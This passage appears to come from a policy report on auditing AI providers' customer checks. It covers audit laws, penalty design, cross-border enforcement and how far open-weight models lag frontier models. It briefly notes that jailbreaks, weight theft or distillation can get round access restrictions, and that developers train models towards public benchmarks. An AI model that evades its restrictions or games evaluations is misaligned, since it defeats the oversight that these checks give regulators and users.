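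### Levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions are mostly limited to one system. At the highest level, they can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important.

Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier developers. The paper's near-term goal for the most advanced developers is Level 2, which requires auditors to use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and consider the whole organisation. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

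A low-level audit of Halden would accept the company's own list of customers. A higher-level audit would rebuild the list from billing and network records. The highest-level audit would have to rule out that Halden runs a second service that appears in none of those records, perhaps by accounting for every chip it owns.

The proposal covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. A barred laboratory's use of a model for routine work, such as formatting spreadsheets, doesn't fit any of these very well. An access regime could use the proposal's levels, but it would have to add customer eligibility to the scope.

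### What current rules let an auditor see

Governments and companies announced a good deal about AI audits in 2026, but most of the legal duties lie in the future.

| Rule or pledge | Position in December 2026 | What the auditor can see | Who chooses and pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July; audits start in 2028 | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | The developer |
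| California SB 813 | Signed in September; state must certify verifiers by 2028 | Depends on rules still to come | Depends on rules still to come |
| California AB 1405 | Passed the legislature in 2026 | Regulates auditors, not their access | Restricts conflicts of interest |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Act in force; code voluntary | The model and its written reasoning, for outside evaluators under the code | The provider under the code; the Commission for its own evaluations |
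| White House accord | Signed in September; not enforceable | Whatever the company agrees to | The company |
| Embedded evaluators | Pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI | Whatever the company agrees to | The company sets the terms |

Illinois's law is the first in the United States to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Cooley (2026) sees the law as part of a shift from requiring companies to describe how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their procedures operate, as the EU already does for large online platforms.

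Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that left the state senate, the developer hires the auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the text doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. Gujarat's rules also appeared to make auditors independent, but plants there still shopped for lenient ones.

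The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials can request the report, but their version is also redacted, although another clause seems to imply that they may sometimes hold the full text. If the redactions hide a finding about a trade secret, the regulator will have trouble ordering the developer to fix the problem.

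The Illinois law doesn't mention customer checks. The audit covers the developer's own written framework for managing catastrophic risk, which roughly means the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The auditor therefore has to examine customer checks only if the developer has promised them in its framework, for example by saying it will verify customers before helping them with virology. A separate section requires private developers to disclose everyone who owns 5% or more of them, but the law doesn't require developers to find out who owns their customers.

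California has focused on regulating auditors. The governor approved SB 813 on 9 September (GovBuddy, 2026). It sets up certification for independent verification organisations, which assess AI models for risk. AB 1405 would create a public registry of AI auditors. According to CalMatters, the bill would let a state agency investigate auditors, remove them from the registry and refer them to the Attorney General. An earlier version, described in LegiList's *AB 1405*, would have barred auditors from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. MLex (2026) calls the two measures a first step towards future audit requirements. This is about right, because they could produce trustworthy auditors before any Californian law requires a developer to hire one.

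Two members of Congress have published a draft bill under which the federal government would license the organisations that audit large developers, and Virginia has told its officials to study whether such a system would work (DLA Piper, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois could accept compliance with the federal rules in place of its own if Congress passes the bill and the federal rules are substantially equivalent or stricter.

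In Europe, the code of practice helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), companies that sign the code must give several independent evaluators free access to the model and to its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The companies must also send the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their risk framework within five business days of confirming it. The code comes closer to customer checks than the American laws do, because it lists control over access to the model among the possible safety measures. The Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint experts, who don't depend on the developer for future work, to do so.

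The voluntary promises are harder to assess. The Associated Press reported in September that six technology companies had signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force. The same month, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work within the company, and OpenAI pledged to match this. An evaluator who works among the staff might learn much faster than a visiting auditor, but would know that the company can end the arrangement.

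None of these rules or pledges specifically requires anyone to audit customer checks. BIS's November rule on rented chips requires suppliers to ask foreign data centres how they check their customers, but a supplier hoping to sell a data centre $100 million worth of servers is not an independent judge of the answers.

### From a corrective order to loss of licence

An audit changes little if a bad result has no consequences. The regulator needs several penalties of increasing severity, because a regulator with only the harshest penalty will rarely dare to use it.

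| Penalty | When it fits | What it would mean for Halden |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective order | A fault that Halden admits and can repair | Repairs within 60 days, then a new test |
| Public finding | The fault is still there at the second test | Awkward questions from large customers |
| Repayment | Halden earned money from customers it should have refused | Loss of that revenue |
| Fine | Staff knew of the fault and left it | A loss greater than what Halden gained |
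| Outside monitor and a freeze on new accounts | Repeated failures | No growth until the checks pass |
| Loss of licence | Halden deceives the auditor or refuses to make repairs | No sales of whatever the licence covers |

The freeze resembles the cap on TD Bank's assets. The last penalty is possible only where the regime grants a licence, for example to export a model or to offer vetted customers abilities that the public doesn't get. A regulator should also be able to withdraw part of a licence. Halden's managers know that a regulator would be reluctant to shut down a service that hospitals use, but it could credibly threaten to stop Halden from selling its least restricted model abroad.

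The size of a fine matters less than people tend to assume, because what deters a company is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it:

smallest fine that deters = gain from skipping the checks ÷ chance of getting caught

Suppose Halden's 50 front companies each spend $400,000 a year, so lax checks bring in $20 million. If the regulator relies on the random sample of 300 files, Halden has about a 1.5% chance of getting caught. For the expected penalty to match the $20 million gain, the fine would have to be about $1.3 billion, or two-thirds of Halden's revenue, and no regulator is likely to impose that for a first offence.

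A regulator could run 60 planted tests and count seven or more acceptances as a violation. With a miss rate of 20%, Halden would fail about 97% of the time, so a fine of a little over $20 million would remove the gain. A careful provider with a miss rate of 2% would fail only about once in 5,000 audits. Even at $5,000 each, the 60 tests would cost only $300,000.

By this measure the fines in the Illinois text are tiny, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. A million dollars is about two hours of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Halden, 3% would be $60 million, so the expected fine would outweigh a $20 million gain if the chance of getting caught is above one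 in three.

The results from Gujarat also suggest how penalties should rise with the severity of a failure. The regulator issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 1.5 times over the pollution limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant was over ten times the limit. Once auditors reported accurately, the dirtiest plants cut their pollution, while moderate offenders barely changed. If a regulator of AI providers punishes only scandals, providers will probably prevent scandals but tolerate a miss rate of 15%. Modest penalties that begin at a low miss rate and increase with it would give every provider a reason to improve.

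Large penalties can also encourage excessive caution. Banks that feared fines filed millions of useless reports and dropped whole groups of honest customers. A regulator can limit this by also fining providers for wrongful refusals, using the results from the honest test customers, and by fining providers much less for faults they find and report themselves.

### Too few auditors, and the danger of ticking boxes

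Brundage and colleagues list the shortage of auditors among the most urgent problems, because few people understand both AI models and auditing, and developers can pay them more. The shortage is real, though several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems or might audit them, and so have an interest in the field's growth.

The shortage of qualified auditors is probably less severe for customer checks than for model safety. Tracing a shareholder through three holding companies is ordinary work for a forensic accountant or a bank examiner. A regime covering 20 model providers and 200 data-centre operators would need fewer than 60 full-time auditors if each model provider required six auditors for 12 weeks and each operator required two for three weeks. This excludes the staff who run the test companies. Perhaps a third of the auditors would have to understand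 filters and account linking. Firms can also form joint teams, with accountants reviewing the files and AI specialists handling the rest.

The state also has costs. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports an official estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for running an earlier version of the auditor registry. Besides listing auditors, the agency would need investigators to handle complaints against them.

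Secrecy is a harder problem to solve. Developers and their customers both have legitimate secrets. On-site reading protects them, but an auditor who may not take notes will write a vaguer report, and readers may learn almost nothing from a public summary with the sensitive parts removed. A test result is easier to publish than a description of how the checks work. A statement such as "Halden accepted 12 of 60 disguised applicants" reveals no trade secrets, and readers can compare the figure with last year's and with other providers'.

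Testing whether controls stop anyone is the best defence against box-ticking. Auditors under pressure tend to check whatever is easy, such as whether a policy exists, who signed it and when staff were last trained. The Illinois text leaves some room for this. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and assess its internal controls, but could do both without such testing.

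To keep auditors honest, Brundage and colleagues want a body to audit them, modelled on the non-profit board that oversees the auditors of American public companies under a 2002 law. The body would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Duflo and colleagues point out that a proposal to require public companies to change auditors regularly was defeated at the time, even though three former chairmen of the securities regulator supported it. Companies like to choose their own auditors, and large AI developers will probably resist losing that choice too.

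## Making the checks hold across borders, and where they do not reach

A company that fails a provider's checks in one country can apply to a provider in another. Suppose a front company for a barred laboratory applies to one provider in each of five countries, and each provider misses 20% of well-disguised owners, as Halden did with its test customers. If the five decisions are independent, the company has a 67% chance of being accepted by at least one provider (1 − 0.8^5). If providers in one country miss 80%, the company will probably find out and apply there first.

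Governments can apply one country's rules abroad, recognise each other's checks, or agree on a standard and inspect one another.

### One country's rules, applied abroad

The United States can make foreign companies follow its rules because they need American chips, and its November rule on rented compute works this way. The AI Diffusion Rule would have gone further. According to National Law Review, it applied US export law to the weights of advanced closed models trained anywhere in the world, if the data centre was built around US-origin chips. A French company that trained a model in France could have needed American permission to send its own weights to Brazil.

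This approach is quick because it needs no treaty, and every provider faces the same test. But the US government can't easily check whether foreigners comply. For example, the January 2026 rule on chip exports to China requires nine certifications, and cloud companies that receive the chips must promise not to transfer model weights trained on them. An American official would have trouble finding out whether a data centre in Guizhou had kept that promise.

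Other governments can also forbid companies to comply. Since 2021 China's Commerce Ministry has had the power to order companies in China not to obey foreign laws that it considers unjustified. A cloud company with customers in both China and the country whose law is blocked may then have to break one country's law to obey the other's.

### Recognising another country's checks

Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's approval as if its own officials had given it. Customs authorities already do this. The United States and the European Union agreed in 2012 to recognise each other's trusted traders, so a company vetted by one gets fewer inspections from the other.

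For AI, the saving could be large. If tracing a company's owners takes an analyst three days at $600 a day, ten countries that each do it spend $18,000, while one check that all ten accept costs $1,800. But a front company approved by the most careless of the ten could use its certificate in the other nine. Each country should therefore measure its miss rate with the same kind of test customers, and the others should suspend recognition of its checks when the rate gets too high.

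Countries can also share refusals. The Australia Group, a set of governments that coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials, has a "no undercut" policy, under which members consult a member that has refused a licence before approving essentially the same sale. In the five-country example, if the first refusal led everyone else to refuse, the front company's chance of approval would fall from 67% to 20%. That assumes the other countries recognise the company when it returns under a new name. Consultation is better than automatic refusal, which would let one mistaken refusal shut an honest company out everywhere.

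A country can't contribute its own test results unless it is allowed to test the models. The US government had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with Britain's AI Security Institute. It reversed that request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the *Telegraph*.

### How the Financial Action Task Force inspects countries

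The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the standards behind most countries' bank checks, has the most developed system of peer review. A team of officials from other countries gives each country two sets of grades. The grades for technical compliance compare its laws with 40 recommendations, and those for effectiveness measure how well it achieves 11 results. A law that makes companies name their owners counts towards technical compliance, but effectiveness depends on whether investigators can find out who owns a company.

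The team reads the laws, sends questions, and spends about two weeks in the country interviewing officials and banks. It then drafts a report, which the FATF's members debate and adopt. The process takes more than a year.

Bad grades lead to closer review. In the round of evaluations that began in 2014, a country qualified for this review if, for example, it got one of the two lowest grades on at least 20 of the 40 recommendations, or the lowest grade on at least six of the 11 results. If it didn't improve enough within a year, the FATF put it on a public list of countries under increased monitoring, known as the grey list, and agreed an action plan with its government. Members review progress up to three times a year, and a team visits the country before it leaves the list. The FATF also keeps a separate blacklist, which includes North Korea and Iran, and asks other countries to take measures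 against those on it.

The FATF can't fine anyone. Most of the pressure comes from banks, which ask customers from a listed country more questions or stop serving them. The International Monetary Fund paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimates that listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. The estimate is uncertain because listed countries often have other problems that put off investors.

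Listing also seems to change laws. Morse (2022), in *The Bankers' Blacklist*, finds that governments on the list were more likely to pass the required laws against terrorist financing. But better laws don't necessarily mean better checks. In its own 2022 review, the FATF found that 76% of countries had satisfactory technical compliance, up from 36% in 2012. On company ownership, 52% had the necessary laws, but only 9% applied them effectively. An access regime that has to exclude front companies depends on effective ownership checks.

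In 2016, FATF evaluators gave the United States the lowest grade on company ownership. The FATF raised the grade in 2024 because of the planned ownership register, but a year later the Treasury exempted American companies, which removed most of the register. The FATF never put the United States on its grey list, and it would be politically difficult for any body to list the country whose currency most banks need.

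An AI version could avoid some of these faults by grading countries mainly on how many disguised test applicants their providers accept. If the tests ran every year, a country that repealed its rules would soon get a worse grade. The grading body would also have to specify what a bad grade means for customers. Otherwise providers might drop a whole country, including its hospitals, just as banks drop whole groups of customers.

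### Certification backed by trade

*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, calls for an International AI Organization, modelled on the FATF and the United Nations bodies for aviation and shipping, to certify countries' rules. A few major countries would found the organisation and agree on minimum standards. It would then examine whether each country had adequate rules and enforced them.

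Members would ban imports of goods that contain AI systems from uncertified countries, and might ban exports of specialised chips to them. A country that wanted chips would therefore have to fix its checks.

The chip ban is the more practical of these sanctions, because few companies make advanced chips. An import ban would be very hard to apply. A Brazilian car might contain a voice assistant, and someone at the port in Rotterdam would have to find out where its developer trained it. Sanctions would also work poorly against the largest countries. If the founders refused to certify China, it could rely on its own chips and models. If they refused to certify the United States, they would have trouble doing without American chips.

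Trager and colleagues leave out AI systems that governments build for military or intelligence purposes, because they expect those to need different rules. This makes agreement more likely, but a certificate would not cover a government's own laboratories. Officials would still have to stop a certified country's army from getting chips through a civilian company.

### The G7's trusted partners

The US order of June 2026 gave US allies a strong reason to seek a joint arrangement. At the G7 summit in Evian-les-Bains from 15 to 17 June, leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced American models. According to The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*, a Reuters report based on diplomatic sources, officials mainly raised the idea with Commerce Secretary Lutnick at and around the opening dinner.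 One source said the partners could be countries or companies.

The checks depend on whether the partner is a country or a company. If it is a country, its government has to decide which organisations get access and answer for them. If it is a company, the provider or the US government has to vet it, and a hospital in an allied country may have to apply to Washington. Anthropic already had some practice in vetting companies abroad, because it had given selected organisations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos before the June order.

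The summit's joint statement did not set up such a scheme. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that the leaders told finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how advanced AI could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. President Macron expected progress on access within weeks, but the G7 doesn't appear to have published an agreed scheme since. The White House has a "trusted partner" programme that gives companies early access to advanced models, though The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes confusion about it outside the administration. Without knowing the criteria, applicants can't prepare evidence and auditors can't check whether officials applied them fairly.

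On 15 November, the United States and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration to protect AI technology, promising to work together against theft and smuggling. The other nine were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.) Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) adds that the signatories will set up working groups, including one on security, and that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later.

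The declaration could help enforcement if the working groups share information about refusals or arrange inspections. Its text covers sensitive technology whose "theft, illicit transfer, or acquisition by hostile actors" would give a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, as quoted in The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). The countries have promised to guard the technology, but none of these reports mentions a right to use American models in return.

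### How dependent countries see it

Macron warned that nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had said at Davos in January, before the June order, that Canada was working with other democracies on AI so that it wouldn't have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant countries and giant cloud companies.

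The European Commission wants both access and independence. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, told the G7 lunch that European use of the best models was in both sides' interest because their financial systems are connected. The Commission is also planning large European computing centres and has proposed laws to support European cloud, AI and chip companies. For countries nearer to Russia, access is also a matter of defence. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that allies can use the same abilities as their adversaries if they move first (Stanciuc, 2026, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*).

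The US government says it has security concerns to resolve and is talking to its allies. Its officials see the San Francisco Declaration as a way for partners to agree on what needs protecting and then protect it together. China describes it as a closed club. Its foreign ministry responded that AI should benefit all humanity and that it opposed exclusive groups.

Companies have started to use independence as a selling point. Lawfare reported in July that the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". But independence is hard to achieve. National Law Review puts the American and Chinese share of computing power for leading AI development at roughly 90%, and notes that the UAE's K2 Think and a version of Singapore's SEA-LION are built on Alibaba's Qwen models. A country that builds on downloaded weights can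 keep running them whatever the American or Chinese government decides, but it still needs one of those two countries for the next version.

### China's Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*.

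The core technology of a large model, including its weights, would need a licence if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 operations of computing.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's leading models, which press reports describe as the top ten.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) names Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as models that reach the parameter threshold. According to the article, the threshold applies to models trained on "important data", China's legal category for data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or the public. Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat important data as a separate ground for control. Under their reading, a model trained entirely on public web pages could still need a licence because of its size.

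The draft distinguishes between using a model and receiving its weights. In answers reposted by the Chinese technology site ITHome, the Commerce Ministry said that a company would not be exporting a model if foreigners used it through an API, a website or an app. Installing it on servers abroad would count as an export. The American order of June, by contrast, required a licence for use through Anthropic's own servers. A regime that covered both countries would first need a common definition of an export.

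The ministry also promised automatic licences for releasing AI technology as open source and for installing it on a Chinese company's own servers abroad. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt. China would also favour its partners by giving extra help to technology exports for joint projects between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it promotes.

Licensing is still a proposal, but exporters have had to register since 16 October. They must register before transferring ownership of a listed technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad or letting a foreign owner take control of it, and in any other case the ministry specifies. 經濟通's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) reports that the form covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected value.

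It is hard to see how an open-weight release fits that form. A developer who publishes weights gives a licence to everyone, including foreigners, but can't name the recipients. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), it is still unsettled which activities need registration. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds no precedent for such an interim duty in earlier revisions, and suggests that Beijing wants data before deciding what to license.

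Comments closed on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still treats the changes as a proposal. China officially describes the revision as routine and says it targets no country. Global Times' *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management* also complains that American investors have made Chinese start-ups move abroad, including an AI video company that moved its whole team to the United States. The duty to register a foreign takeover would give Beijing advance notice of such moves.

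### When obeying one law breaks another

Suppose a provider in Milan refuses an applicant, and an American regulator asks for the applicant's passport image, selfie and logs. European law restricts sending personal data outside the EU, and is stricter about facial data used to identify someone. A foreign authority's order isn't normally enough, so unless an international agreement supports it, the provider needs another legal basis for the transfer. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without the Chinese government's approval.

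Officials can ask for evidence through legal-assistance treaties, but such requests often take months. If the provider deletes its logs after 30 days, the logs will be gone by then. The Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, lets one country ask another to preserve data quickly while the slower request goes through. An access regime should include a similar procedure for countries outside that treaty.

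Most audits don't require sending the files abroad. An approved auditor in Milan can examine them there and report that the provider wrongly accepted 12 of 60 test customers. For an individual refusal, the auditor could confirm, without sending the passport, that the owner is in a barred country. Other countries would have to trust the auditor, so they should be able to send their own test customers to the same provider.

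Checks on nationality can also break discrimination law. Vera, the Russian citizen in Lisbon, counts as a customer under a 2018 EU regulation that generally stops traders from refusing people electronic services because of their nationality. The regulation allows exceptions for requirements of EU and member state law, but not for those of US law. Britain's Equality Act treats nationality as part of race and applies to services as well as jobs. If a provider obeyed a US order by serving an American in London and refusing her French neighbour, the neighbour would have at least an arguable claim.

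Checks on staff raise a similar problem. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle US Justice Department claims that its export checks had discriminated against non-citizen workers. American law allows such discrimination when another law requires it, but the company asked for more than the export rules required. Checking where a customer lives or who owns its business usually carries less legal risk than checking citizenship, and suits most regimes' purposes better.

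### When there is no provider to check the user

Even a perfect agreement between governments would not cover someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers, because no provider sees the request, filters the answer or keeps a log.

The equipment is affordable for a company or a criminal group. A model with 2 trillion parameters, compressed to four bits each, takes up 1 terabyte. An eight-chip H100 server has 640 gigabytes of memory on its chips, so two servers can hold the model and leave some memory for running it. At $200,000 each, they would cost $400,000 and draw about 20 kilowatts. Renting the 16 chips at $2 an hour each would cost $32 an hour and use about 2% of the limit in the November rule. A 70-billion-parameter model compressed in the same way fits on a single chip.

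People use such models widely. National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models processed about 61% of the text on OpenRouter, a service that sends customers' requests to different models. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and may care more about price than most companies, so the figure doesn't represent the whole market. Just Security argues that the spread of these models is far harder to contain than a physical supply chain.

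In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. He argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. One candidate is the moment before publication, when a government can still stop or delay a release. Another is the computing power needed to run thousands of copies or train the next model. Cloud companies that host open-weight models can also check and filter their customers, though a refused customer can download the model instead. Compute controls therefore do more against mass fraud, which needs many copies, than against a single break-in, which may need only two servers.

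The governments that could stop a release before publication have moved closer to doing so. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that Washington and Beijing had signalled plans to rein in open-weight models. If China turned its automatic licences into real reviews, access regimes elsewhere would become more effective, but companies that rely on Chinese models would lose future versions. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes this uncertainty about future versions for Indian businesses that use DeepSeek and Alibaba models.

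Theft has the same effect as publication, except that fewer people get the weights. A thief could copy 1 terabyte in a little over two hours over a connection of 1 gigabit a second. If the provider limited outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights to 10 megabits a second, copying would take more than nine days, which would give the provider's security staff time to notice. Customer checks don't help, because the thief may be an employee or a hacker who never applied for an account.

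A customer whom Anthropic refuses can open an account with a Chinese provider, which has its own identity checks and filters but no duty to enforce American rules. That provider can still stop people from using its model for crime, and its government may want it to. Rival countries are therefore more likely to cooperate on preventing misuse than on excluding each other's companies. The United States and China were discussing how to share methods of testing advanced AI before their leaders met in Shenzhen in November, according to VOA. An emergency channel they had discussed in September was not yet operating.

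### How far behind open-weight models are

How much these gaps matter depends on how quickly open-weight models acquire the abilities that a provider restricts. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models lagged the best models by about three months on average. That December, the UK AI Security Institute put the lag at four to eight months. National Law Review reports two later comparisons by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US evaluators at NIST.

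| Evaluator | Date | What the evaluator compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open-weight models and the best models over time | About 3 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | December 2025 | Open and closed models generally | 4 to 8 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the leading models | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | About 6 months |

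These figures don't show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. An average over many releases isn't comparable with a figure for one model, and DeepSeek V4 Pro may not have been the best open-weight model on every test in May. The size of the lag also depends on how the months are counted. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, only about four months later.

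The choice of tests can change the answer even more. Developers can train their models towards well-known public benchmarks, which makes the models look closer to the best than they would on unseen questions. In July, Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on a major coding leaderboard about five weeks after Fable 5's release, but that doesn't show that it could match Fable 5 at finding flaws in a bank's network.

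The evaluators also have to decide how much computing a model may use to answer. Goemans and colleagues cite a case in which DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. A patient attacker may accept the extra computing this requires. Tools shorten the lag further, because once someone describes a good method for directing a model, anyone can copy it. An access regime should therefore measure the lag separately for each ability it restricts, using the tools and computing power an attacker could realistically have.

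### What four to eight months can buy

If open-weight models lag the best models by six months, restricting access to a new ability delays attackers who depend on open models by about six months. The delay can be shorter if somebody jailbreaks the restricted model, steals its weights or distils it. The same delay applies to each new model, so defenders with access to the best models stay ahead of these attackers as long as the lag holds.

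For computer security, the useful part of the delay is what remains after defenders have done their work:

time to spare = lag − wait for access − time to find flaws − time to install repairs

Suppose the operators of a country's hospitals need two months to search their systems for flaws and three months to install repairs.

| Lag | Access after one week | Access after two months |
|---|---|---|
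| 4 months | More than a month late | 3 months late |
| 6 months | About three weeks to spare | 1 month late |
| 8 months | Almost 3 months to spare | 1 month to spare |

At a six-month lag, the wait for access decides whether the hospitals finish their repairs in time. A government that takes two months to decide whether an ally's hospitals are trusted partners uses up a third of the delay that its own restriction created. The hospitals still benefit if they finish late, because attackers can't use the flaws they have already repaired, and they can repair the most exposed systems first.

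Preparing for some dangers takes longer than any lag in the table. The first widely authorised Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence, and vaccinating most people took longer still. A restriction on biological abilities therefore can't provide enough time to develop and distribute a vaccine from scratch, but it can give DNA companies time to improve their screening, and health services time to stock protective equipment and test their plans. Goemans and colleagues recommend this kind of preparation, which they call societal resilience, as a complement to controls on AI.
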